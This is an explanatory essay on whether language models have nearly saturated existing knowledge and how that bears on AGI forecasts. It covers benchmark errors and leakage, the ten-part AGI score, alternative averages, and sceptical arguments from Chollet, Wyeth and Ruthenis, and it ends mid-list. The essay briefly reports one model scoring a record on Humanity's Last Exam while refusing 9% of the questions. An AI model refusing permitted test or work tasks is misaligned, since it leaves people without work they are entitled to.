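# Whether language models have nearly saturated existing knowledge, and what that implies for AGI timelines

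## What it would mean for a model's knowledge to be near saturation

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. The leading models of 2026 can answer most factual questions that an educated person can, and some researchers conclude that little existing knowledge remains for these models to learn. The usual word for this is saturation, the point at which further progress barely changes a measure.

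The claim matters for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, because it can support two opposite conclusions. If knowledge was most of what machines lacked, saturation means AGI is close. If models improved mainly by absorbing what people had already written, that source of improvement is running out, and AGI may be further off than the last few years suggest. Which conclusion is right depends on which measure has stopped changing and on where models get their abilities.

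### Where a model's abilities come from

To train a language model, developers split a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right token, so the penalty is 0.69 if *p* was one half and 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. When the text is "The capital of Mongolia is", the model can keep its penalty low only if its parameters somehow hold the name Ulaanbaatar. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that next-word prediction is a special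 task because it requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

Developers then train the model on feedback. People or other models compare its answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. A related method uses tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, so nobody needs to have written out the solution beforehand.

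Models also gain ability from the computation they do while answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, sometimes many thousands of tokens, before giving a final answer. Of these sources of ability, only text prediction draws directly on the stock of human writing, so a shortage of new text would not by itself stop the gains from feedback, checkable tasks or longer reasoning.

### Four claims under one word

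Someone who calls models' knowledge "saturated" may mean any of the following:

- Scores on a test have come close to their maximum, so that better models can no longer show that they are better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, speaks of "benchmark saturation" in this sense, a benchmark being a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.
- The parameters already store nearly all the facts that the training text offered.
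- Developers have already used nearly all the human writing they can get.
- Models have absorbed everything that people know, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

Any of these can hold while another fails. For example, a model could score full marks in undergraduate biology without having learned how many paired tendons are supported by a small paired bone near a hummingbird's tail. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) give this as a sample question in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

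Conversely, a model can store a fact and still do badly on a test that requires applying it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 with the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, and the model correctly spelled it out as parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on. It then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

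A developer could likewise train a model on every page ever digitised, and the model could still retain nothing of a fact from one decades-old paper. Even when a model has stored a fact in its parameters, it may fail to recall it when asked in an unfamiliar way. Developers could also run out of text even though much human knowledge was never in it. The consortium behind the hummingbird question deliberately included questions based on contributors' own experiments, and outside reviewers often struggled to confirm the answers from the published literature.

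### MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

Most talk of saturation rests on test scores, and the standard example is MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the researchers put expert level at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

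The MMLU test was thought likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", but it served as one for only a few years. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported that the Chinchilla model scored 67.6%, above the 63.4% that expert forecasters had expected for June 2023. Leading models later passed 90%, and MMLU no longer distinguished between them.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised a successor, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of it. About three quarters of the questions require an exact short answer, which makes guessing less effective. The tasks include translating a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone and identifying which syllables of a verse in Psalm 104 end in a consonant sound, based on recent research into how medieval scholars pronounced Biblical Hebrew.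 Nearly a thousand contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

The organisers tested each question on the models of the day before a human reviewer saw it. An exact-answer question passed only if every model, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and reviewers cut those to 6,000 candidates before the final selection. The low scores at launch, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, are therefore partly due to this filter, which removed questions these models could answer.

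Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in the organisers' own evaluation. The best result by 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The article puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions, according to deeplearning.ai's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. As of late 2026, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' independent leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, is 74.3%, from Claude Fable 5.2.

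That last figure comes from the model's maximum effort setting. Two settings lower, the same model scores 66.2%. The parameters are the same at both settings, so the eight-point difference comes from extra computation during answering rather than extra stored facts. More computation does not always help, though. When the exam's organisers tested several reasoning models from 2025, accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of output length up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell.

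### When the ceiling belongs to the test

Test scores can stop rising because models have no room left to improve or because the test can no longer measure improvement. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated from the results that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked, many of them plainly wrong answers in the key. One faulty question presents sending the American army to West Africa as a way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. The errors also changed how models ranked. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 ranked sixteenth in virology on all the questions but first, at 93%, on those without errors.

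A model that answered every sound MMLU question correctly and earned nothing on the faulty ones would score about 93.5%. A higher score would require luck, a good guess at what the examiner had meant, or exposure to the answer key in training. Gema and colleagues found possible signs of such exposure in professional law and formal logic, where some models matched the official key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. That is hard to explain unless the models had memorised the questions.

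HLE has the same problem on a larger scale. Its organisers' final audit put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%, so the practical ceiling may be nearer 85% than 100%, and a score of 74.3% may be closer to the top than it looks. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions and accepted only 668 unchanged. They repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, some because the team lacked the expertise to settle them. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Uncorrected HLE scores seem to understate what models can do by enough to matter once scores get high.

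Leaks, by contrast, can inflate scores, because a public test's questions can end up in training data. The HLE organisers list models released after the exam separately, because those models' developers had access to the questions, and they keep a private set to check for overfitting. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with web search, it blocked pages known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for answers found through search, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of those tests. These steps guard against looking up answers during the test, but they don't address questions that were in the model's training data. Even without a leak, developers can aim their training at the test, which the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* likens to cramming.

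Whether a test looks saturated also depends on how it is scored. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% on single tries, which looks like saturation, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed every time across a family of closely related prompts.

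### Knowledge, reasoning and two kinds of novelty

Exams such as MMLU and HLE test a mix of abilities that have different implications for AGI. Knowledge here means what a model can state correctly from its parameters, without looking anything up. For example, "What is the capital of Mongolia?" tests only knowledge, because if the parameters don't yield Ulaanbaatar, reasoning for longer won't produce it.

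Reasoning means reaching an answer by intermediate steps. In one MMLU question, 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the task is to find how many daps equal 42 baps. The units are made up, so there are no facts about them to remember. The first step is to convert 42 baps to 70 yaps, and the second is to convert 70 yaps to 40 daps.

"Novel" is the more ambiguous word, because it can describe a problem or a result. A problem is novel for a model if it is unlike anything in training. One HLE question, in plain words, starts with two counters at the two ends of a link in a network. At each step, a coin toss picks one counter, which jumps to a random point linked to the other counter's position. The problem is to find the networks in which the counters end up equally likely to occupy any link, either way round. The network must be in one piece, and its points must not divide into two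 groups with every link running from one group to the other. If they did, each counter would stay in its own group, because every point linked to the other counter lies there, and half of the possible positions would be out of reach. The tools are standard, but HLE's rules required original work, so the question was presumably new to every model when it was written. Now that it has been published, it can no longer be presumed new.

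A result is novel if nobody had it before. An exam with an answer key can't test for this kind of novelty, because whoever wrote the key already had the result. For example, Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. No one knew whether this was true until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof developed with the company's model Claude. Kelly and colleagues mention the proof as one of the achievements that make failures at counting mugs so odd.

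In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed a related distinction in people between crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on either. The two correlate well enough in humans that a vocabulary test is a fair guide to general ability, because someone who knows many words probably learned them quickly from ordinary reading. The inference is weaker for a model trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, argues that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people do after reading far less than they have.

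### From saturation to a date

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined level of AI arrives, such as a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by 2032. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has already arrived comes from differing definitions. Agüera y Arcas holds that it arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. OpenAI said it might have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of its Astra model on 3 September 2026. Bach thinks today's machines do not yet qualify.

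High exam scores are not enough to show saturation under the more demanding definitions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created HLE, wrote that high accuracy on it would not by itself suggest AGI, or even the ability to do research unaided. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included Fable 5.2, the top model in the HLE table, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

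There are three competing views on what the state of models' knowledge implies for AGI timelines. The first is that knowledge is the part of general intelligence that is nearly finished, and that a short list of gaps remains, which a ten-part AGI score is meant to measure. The second is that storing knowledge was never the hard part, so its near saturation is little help in predicting when machines will learn and adapt as people do. The third is that timelines depend on how fast AI research is moving, and above all on how much of that research AI systems can take over, rather than on what models know.

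## The view that knowledge is nearly complete and a short list of gaps remains

Anyone who claims that only a few gaps remain needs a list of everything that general intelligence requires. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides one. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had earlier led the work on MMLU. The 32 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of companies' claims about language models. They define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" (breadth and depth) of a well-educated adult. This standard excludes physical skills and is based on one educated person, who knows far less than all educated people combined. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

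### Ten abilities, ten points each

The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies nearly all major IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory by building on Cattell's split between fluid and crystallised intelligence and using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who can repeat digits backwards also keep track of a changing list well, both tests probably draw on one ability, working memory. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities beneath it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

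Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the broad ones and gave each 10 points, so that a score of 100 means AGI. Each ability has several parts, each worth 1 to 6 points. Graders get a description of each part and some sample tasks, then use the best tests available to decide how many points a model has earned. Because there is no fixed set of questions, developers can't simply train a model on the exam, but two graders can arrive at different totals.

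| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Missing from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 | 6 |
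| Long-term memory storage | Lasting learning from new experience | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 43 |

### Where GPT-5 lost its points

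General knowledge accounts for only 1 of the 43 points GPT-5 is missing. It earned 29 of 30 points in the three abilities closest to schoolwork and 28 of 70 in the other seven. Its score is more than double GPT-4's, but knowledge contributed only 1 of the 30 points gained, while reasoning contributed 7 and mathematics and hearing contributed 6 each.

Storage accounts for 10 of the missing points and retrieval for 6, so memory makes up more than a third of the shortfall. The claim that knowledge is nearly complete is hard to assess here because retrieval includes hallucinations. GPT-5 earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency, which involves tasks like listing palindromes or uses for a pencil, and none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations. One sample prompt asks for the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that he never campaigned there. GPT-4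 also scored zero on avoiding hallucinations, so whatever GPT-5 had learned beyond GPT-4 did not raise that score.

Few people would call someone knowledgeable if they regularly made up campaigns. Combining knowledge and retrieval into one category gives GPT-5 13 points out of 20, or 65%, compared with 90% for knowledge alone. Adding storage, on the grounds that knowing things involves being able to learn them, lowers the score to 43%.

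CHC theory allows more than one way to divide these abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) lists long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability. Merging the two here would leave nine abilities and raise GPT-5's total to 61, because memory would make up a ninth of the score instead of a fifth.

Distinguishing knowledge from hallucination is still useful in practice because the two can improve at different rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, attributed most of the gain to greater knowledge and only a little to fewer hallucinations.

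### Three sizes of advance

Adam Khoja, one of the definition's authors, used the scores to work out what remained to be done. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort advances in AI into three sizes. The smallest is ordinary research and engineering, or "business as usual". A "standard breakthrough" is on the scale of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the whole field, as pretrained Transformers did. (The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models.)

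They expected ordinary engineering to close nearly all the gaps:

- Vision: on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8% fifteen months later. People average 88.9%, so 60% of the gap had closed. Models did much worse on IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically plausible. The best of them barely beat chance.
- Reasoning: on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got a description in words instead of the picture. An engineer also found that enlarging a visual puzzle, without changing its logic, made models much worse at it. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models reason well enough but see badly.
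- Working memory: GPT-5 had full marks for text, and all 6 missing points involve sound or images. On MindCube, a test of memory for spatial layouts, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below the human average.
- Hearing: the voice models of a startup, Sesame AI, outperformed those of the largest AI companies. That suggests the large companies had neglected audio, since a much smaller one could do better.
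- Speed: GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates faster than people, but it is slow with images, sound and computer use. Speed at a given level of performance had been improving every year.
- Hallucinations: GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts without internet access. Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often and came close to the human rate.

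The evidence for these items is uneven. The large rise in SPACE scores is a fair reason to expect a further rise. IntPhys 2 scores had not risen, so Khoja and Hiscott relied on the observation that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that an intuitive grasp of the physical world may require more fundamental advances. If so, at least one item on this list belongs in a larger size category.

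### Why continual learning was the exception

The storage points measure continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after training has ended. The sample tasks are easy for people, such as remembering the name of someone met yesterday, summarising the ending of a draft novel read the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because their parameters stay fixed once training ends, whatever a user tells them.

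A model can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can consider at one time. Developers often put whole documents or earlier conversations there, which can look like memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability is used to make up for a weak one. It takes a lot of computation because the model has to process all the material again, and they argue that it breaks down on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. They also consider web search a contortion. Search can supply a fact that the model fails to recall, but it does not give the model a memory of its own experience.

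Khoja and Hiscott thought storage was the only gap that needed a breakthrough. For the other gaps, they could usually point to a rising score, a competitor that already did better, or a method known to work. They had none of these for storage. Two generations of models had scored zero, and there was no established method for updating a model safely and usefully as it worked.

They expected a standard breakthrough to be enough, because the candidate solutions resembled existing techniques. One is to attach a small extra set of weights to the model and keep adjusting it with new experience. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested training models specifically to learn from their context, and perhaps updating their weights while they read it. This evidence is weaker than a benchmark trend, because it shows only that large companies were working on the problem and had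 ideas, and those companies' leaders have reasons to sound confident.

### Khoja's forecast

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja wrote that the latest models had increased this confidence, but did not change the dates or percentages. The forecast is Khoja's own. *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-wrote, said only that a score of 100 was unlikely within the next year.

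With a threshold of 95, a model must earn at least half the storage points to pass, because full marks on everything else would give it only 90. But a model that failed every hallucination test could still pass with 96 if it earned full marks elsewhere. Someone who wanted AGI to be reliable about facts might not accept that such a model qualifies.

Two months after the essay, Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave an 80% chance that some system would earn at least 8 of the 10 storage points by the end of 2028. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything else is ordinary engineering. If storage has an 80% chance and a score above 95 has only a 50% chance by the same date, there is at least a 30% chance that storage is largely solved but no released model has passed the threshold. Slow release could explain some of this, since the storage prediction doesn't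 require a public model. The rest must reflect doubt that the supposedly easier gaps will close in time.

Ren and Khoja also gave an 85% chance that hallucinations would be roughly solved by the end of 2028, but they would count a system that searches the internet and reliably cites its sources as a solution. Under the definition, search is a contortion and earns no credit for recall, so their prediction could come true while the retrieval score stayed low.

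Other forecasters were less optimistic. In December 2025, the market *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, put the chance of a release before 2029 at 30%, compared with Khoja's 50%. It put the chance at 44% before 2030 and 60% before 2032. A small play-money market is weak evidence about the future, but it shows that people can accept the same definition and still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive.

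### Equal weights and an easy knowledge test

Giving every ability 10 points is simple, but it gives some skills strange weights. Pointer speed, tested by drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, is worth 1 point. That is half as much as all of science and the same as adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 lost more points on speed than on vision.

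The total is sensitive to these choices. GPT-5 would score 68 if the three school-like abilities made up half the total instead of 30%, and 46 if they made up a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. GPT-5's 9 out of 10 for knowledge is the same under any weighting.

The score of 9 reflects a modest standard. The test covers what most well-educated people know or have come across. Sample questions ask what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, what shape a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule has and what Iran's Guardian Council does. GPT-5 had full marks in everything except culture, where it earned 1 point out of 2. Culture includes current affairs, and a model's parameters can't contain news from after its training. GPT-5 scored only 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, which is far more specialised.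 The claim that knowledge is nearly complete is therefore true of an educated adult's general knowledge, but the score provides no evidence on whether models have absorbed most of what humanity has written.

The list may also be too short. Factor analysis identifies abilities by how people differ from one another, so it can easily miss an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree, and a machine might lack that ability. The list does include some tasks that are trivial for people, such as judging whether a video is physically plausible, but it may omit others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a different taxonomy of the mental abilities that AGI should match.

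*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, rates the ten-part score highly for breadth. Because the score's structure comes from earlier psychology, a developer cannot quietly drop the abilities on which its model does badly. The audit also notes that breadth here means coverage of many domains and does not require a system to cope with new conditions. The definition also leaves out autonomous agency, the capacity to pursue goals independently, so a model could score 100 without having shown that it can run a project by itself.

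### Averages that penalise a zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up points because it lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Reasoning draws on working memory, and learning requires lasting memory, so a severe weakness in one ability should limit the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and note that a model with a score of 90 but no ability to store lasting memories would have a form of amnesia.

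Fourati's alternative is to use a family of averages. Each ability gets a score *s* from 0 to 100, and the average over ten abilities is

((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

where the exponent *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. With only two abilities, scored 100 and 25, the three averages are 62.5, 50 and 40. The final measure is the average of the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

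A score of zero makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean undefined, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Fourati used an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5 and got a final measure of 24. The table below repeats the calculation with the current scores and replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks, the value that reproduces Fourati's published results. The last column shows the results if GPT-5 earned 3 of the 10 storage points and nothing else changed, a case Fourati also considers.

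| Average | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 3 storage points |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 57 | 60 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 49 | 57 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 15 | 54 |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0 | 51 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 49 |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 23 | 54 |

On this measure GPT-5 was less than a quarter of the way to AGI, instead of more than half. But nearly all of the difference comes from its zero for storage. Three points there would raise the ordinary score by 3 and Fourati's by 31. The geometric mean of 15 is also unreliable, because it depends on the value used in place of zero. It would be 10 if that value were a millionth of one percentage point, and 0 with a true zero.

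Fourati supports the figure of 24 by noting that it is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where versions of the model scored between about 10% and 18%. But this is only one kind of test, and an easier one would have matched the higher figure. The assumption that a missing ability weakens the others is also questionable for machines, since GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing despite having no memory storage.

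Fourati's stronger point is that the score within each ability is also a weighted arithmetic mean. Using weighted geometric means instead cuts GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19%, because the model scored zero on adaptation. Hearing falls from 60% to about 1%, but general knowledge falls only from 90% to 87%. Knowledge still looks nearly complete under this stricter method, but the list of gaps begins to look longer.

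The choice of average matters less for Khoja's forecast than for judging how far models have come, because the averages nearly agree once a model reaches the threshold of 95. Among profiles with an arithmetic mean of 95, the most lopsided has nine abilities at 100% and one at 50%. Its geometric mean is 93 and its harmonic mean is 91.

### What changed in 2026

Nobody appears to have published an AGI score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the official page for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Any estimate of the remaining gaps has to come from other tests, whose results do not convert neatly into points on the AGI score.

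Language models have clearly improved at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *Tycho* (2026) reports that the best score under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover, rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. The reasoning points that GPT-5 lost were for induction and adaptation, which require much the same skill as these puzzles, so a regrade would probably recover some of them.

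The evidence on vision is less clear. Kelly and colleagues' mug-counting task and others like it suggest that the best models now usually see well enough, but still fail too often for work that requires them to succeed every time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works. That lends some support to Khoja and Hiscott's guess about ordinary engineering, but a video generator that has learned some physics is not the same as a general model that can tell a possible event from an impossible one.

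Evidence on continual learning is harder to interpret because people use the term to mean different things. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* applies it to a model that carries lessons from one level of a game to the next. This learning is useful, but it happens within a single session, and a model can do it with its context window alone. The storage tests measure what the model retains after the session ends.

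One experiment from November 2026 did make lasting changes to a model's weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a language model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. The model compared the answers it had finished with those that ran out of room, and found a pattern in its internal activity associated with running out. It then edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen before.

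The edit lasted, and the model worked it out from its own mistakes, which makes this closer to continual learning than a longer context window is. But the edit corrected a habit of not finishing. It did not store a name, story or procedure the model had come across at work, which the ten storage points require. A single successful edit also falls short of the breakthrough Ren and Khoja describe, in which a system learns from its errors and from written feedback over several weeks of work and generally does not repeat its mistakes.

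## The view that stored knowledge is not general intelligence

A language model trained on millions of books has had far more preparation than a person who takes the same exam, so an equal score does not necessarily mean equal ability. To account for this difference, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, regardless of how many it already has.

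### Skill that practice can buy

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, quotes the short form of the definition: "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The scope is the range of tasks that matter. Efficiency depends on the system's priors (what it knew at the start, such as rules an engineer wrote in), on its experience (the practice or data it then gets), and on generalisation difficulty, which is how much of the solution it has to work out because its training didn't supply it. Leaving out some weights, a system that masters a task earns

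generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in scope. Suppose two systems master the same game, and the game is equally unfamiliar to both. If one of them needed a hundred times as much prior knowledge and practice, it earns a hundredth of the credit. A system whose training already contained the solution earns nothing, because the difficulty is zero.

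Chess is Chollet's main example. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that a champion chess program would need planning, learning and other general abilities, because human players use them. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them, and researchers learned almost nothing about human thought from its success. Practice can produce skill just as engineering can. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

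The extreme case is a lookup table, such as a program that stores millions of game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough entries it would play very well. Each new entry would improve its play, but only at this game. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were close to this.

People aren't born knowing chess and have limited time to learn it, so anyone who plays well must be good at learning. That inference fails for a machine, as it does with vocabulary tests.

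Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people want only one particular task done. A company that needs its invoices processed won't care how many examples the model needed. The definition therefore matters for forecasts only if much of people's work keeps changing in ways that training can't cover in advance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, assumes that it does. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

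### Everything memorised and nothing discovered

In early 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the same suspicion without relying on a definition of intelligence. He had been asking why models that had memorized nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He said that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the question and reports that, by his account, nobody had given a good answer.

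That February Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, published a fuller version. Wyeth (2025), in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, wrote that language models had proved no theorem anyone cared about and had made no new connection in any science. With Patel's question as the second premise, the argument runs as follows:

1. Language models have memorised more than any person could.
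2. A person who knew that much would connect facts from different fields and discover things.
3. Language models have discovered nothing important.
4. Therefore they lack some ability that people have, and more knowledge will not supply it.

Wyeth suspected that the missing abilities included learning efficiently from new material, retaining what was learned, and planning over long periods. Nobody knew how to build these, and earlier advances in neural networks had taken decades, so Wyeth's natural guess was that AGI would take decades too. This last step is much weaker than the rest of the argument, because a missing ability could still be developed soon, and the history of neural networks offers only a few cases to extrapolate from.

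One reader objected to the second premise, arguing that almost no humans have discovered anything important either. Wyeth replied that the models' lack of discoveries is surprising because they have knowledge that most humans don't. Wyeth also pointed to failures on more ordinary tasks. Models could not complete a project that would take a mediocre mid-level employee a week, and a literature review Wyeth requested from OpenAI's Deep Research was too flawed to use.

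Wyeth had explained the missing ability by arguing that training on the next token leaves a model no room to deliberate. Another reader pointed out that later predictions draw on the model's internal work on earlier tokens, so training also rewards preparation for words far ahead. Wyeth conceded that this removed "a fairly load-bearing part" of the theory. The objection did not affect the four-step argument, which rests on what models had done rather than on how they work.

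The third premise attracted the most dispute. Abram Demski asked readers for counterexamples and offered a second-hand story about a chemist whose synthesis kept failing until a language model explained the failure and suggested a change that worked. The chemist found no trace of the idea online. A reader proposed FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs and an evolutionary search kept the best. Some of these programs built a set of 512 points in eight dimensions that was of interest to mathematicians. Neither case was decisive, because the first was an anecdote and the language model in the second was one component of a larger search.

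The exchange did produce a usable test. Wyeth's standard was "conceptual knowledge production", which a proof of any open conjecture would meet unless someone had made up the conjecture for the purpose. When asked, Wyeth said that a model becoming the main contributor to a correct and fairly novel paper in mathematics or theoretical physics "would completely change my mind".

The proofs that AI found in 2026 easily meet this standard, so the third premise is now false and the argument no longer supports its conclusion. Models may still lack an important ability, but a failure to make discoveries can no longer be the evidence for that.

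### Ruthenis's predictions about mathematics

A month after Wyeth's essay, Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* (2025), which made the sceptical view specific enough to check. Adapting an idea from Wyeth, Ruthenis describes a model's competence as limited to separate problems whose solutions were in its training data, and to problems very similar to them. Two tasks may look alike to a person, who could do both, while the model can do only one because only that one is close to a problem in its training data. This is similar to Chollet's lookup table, and it would explain why models fail so unpredictably.

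Several predictions followed:

- Models would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, though it might take years.
- Much longer chains of reasoning would probably not lead to models "solving" mathematics.
- Training on tasks with checkable answers would not carry over meaningfully to tasks without them.
- By the 2030s language models would be very useful tools, and AGI would require a different approach, perhaps 5 to 15 years away.

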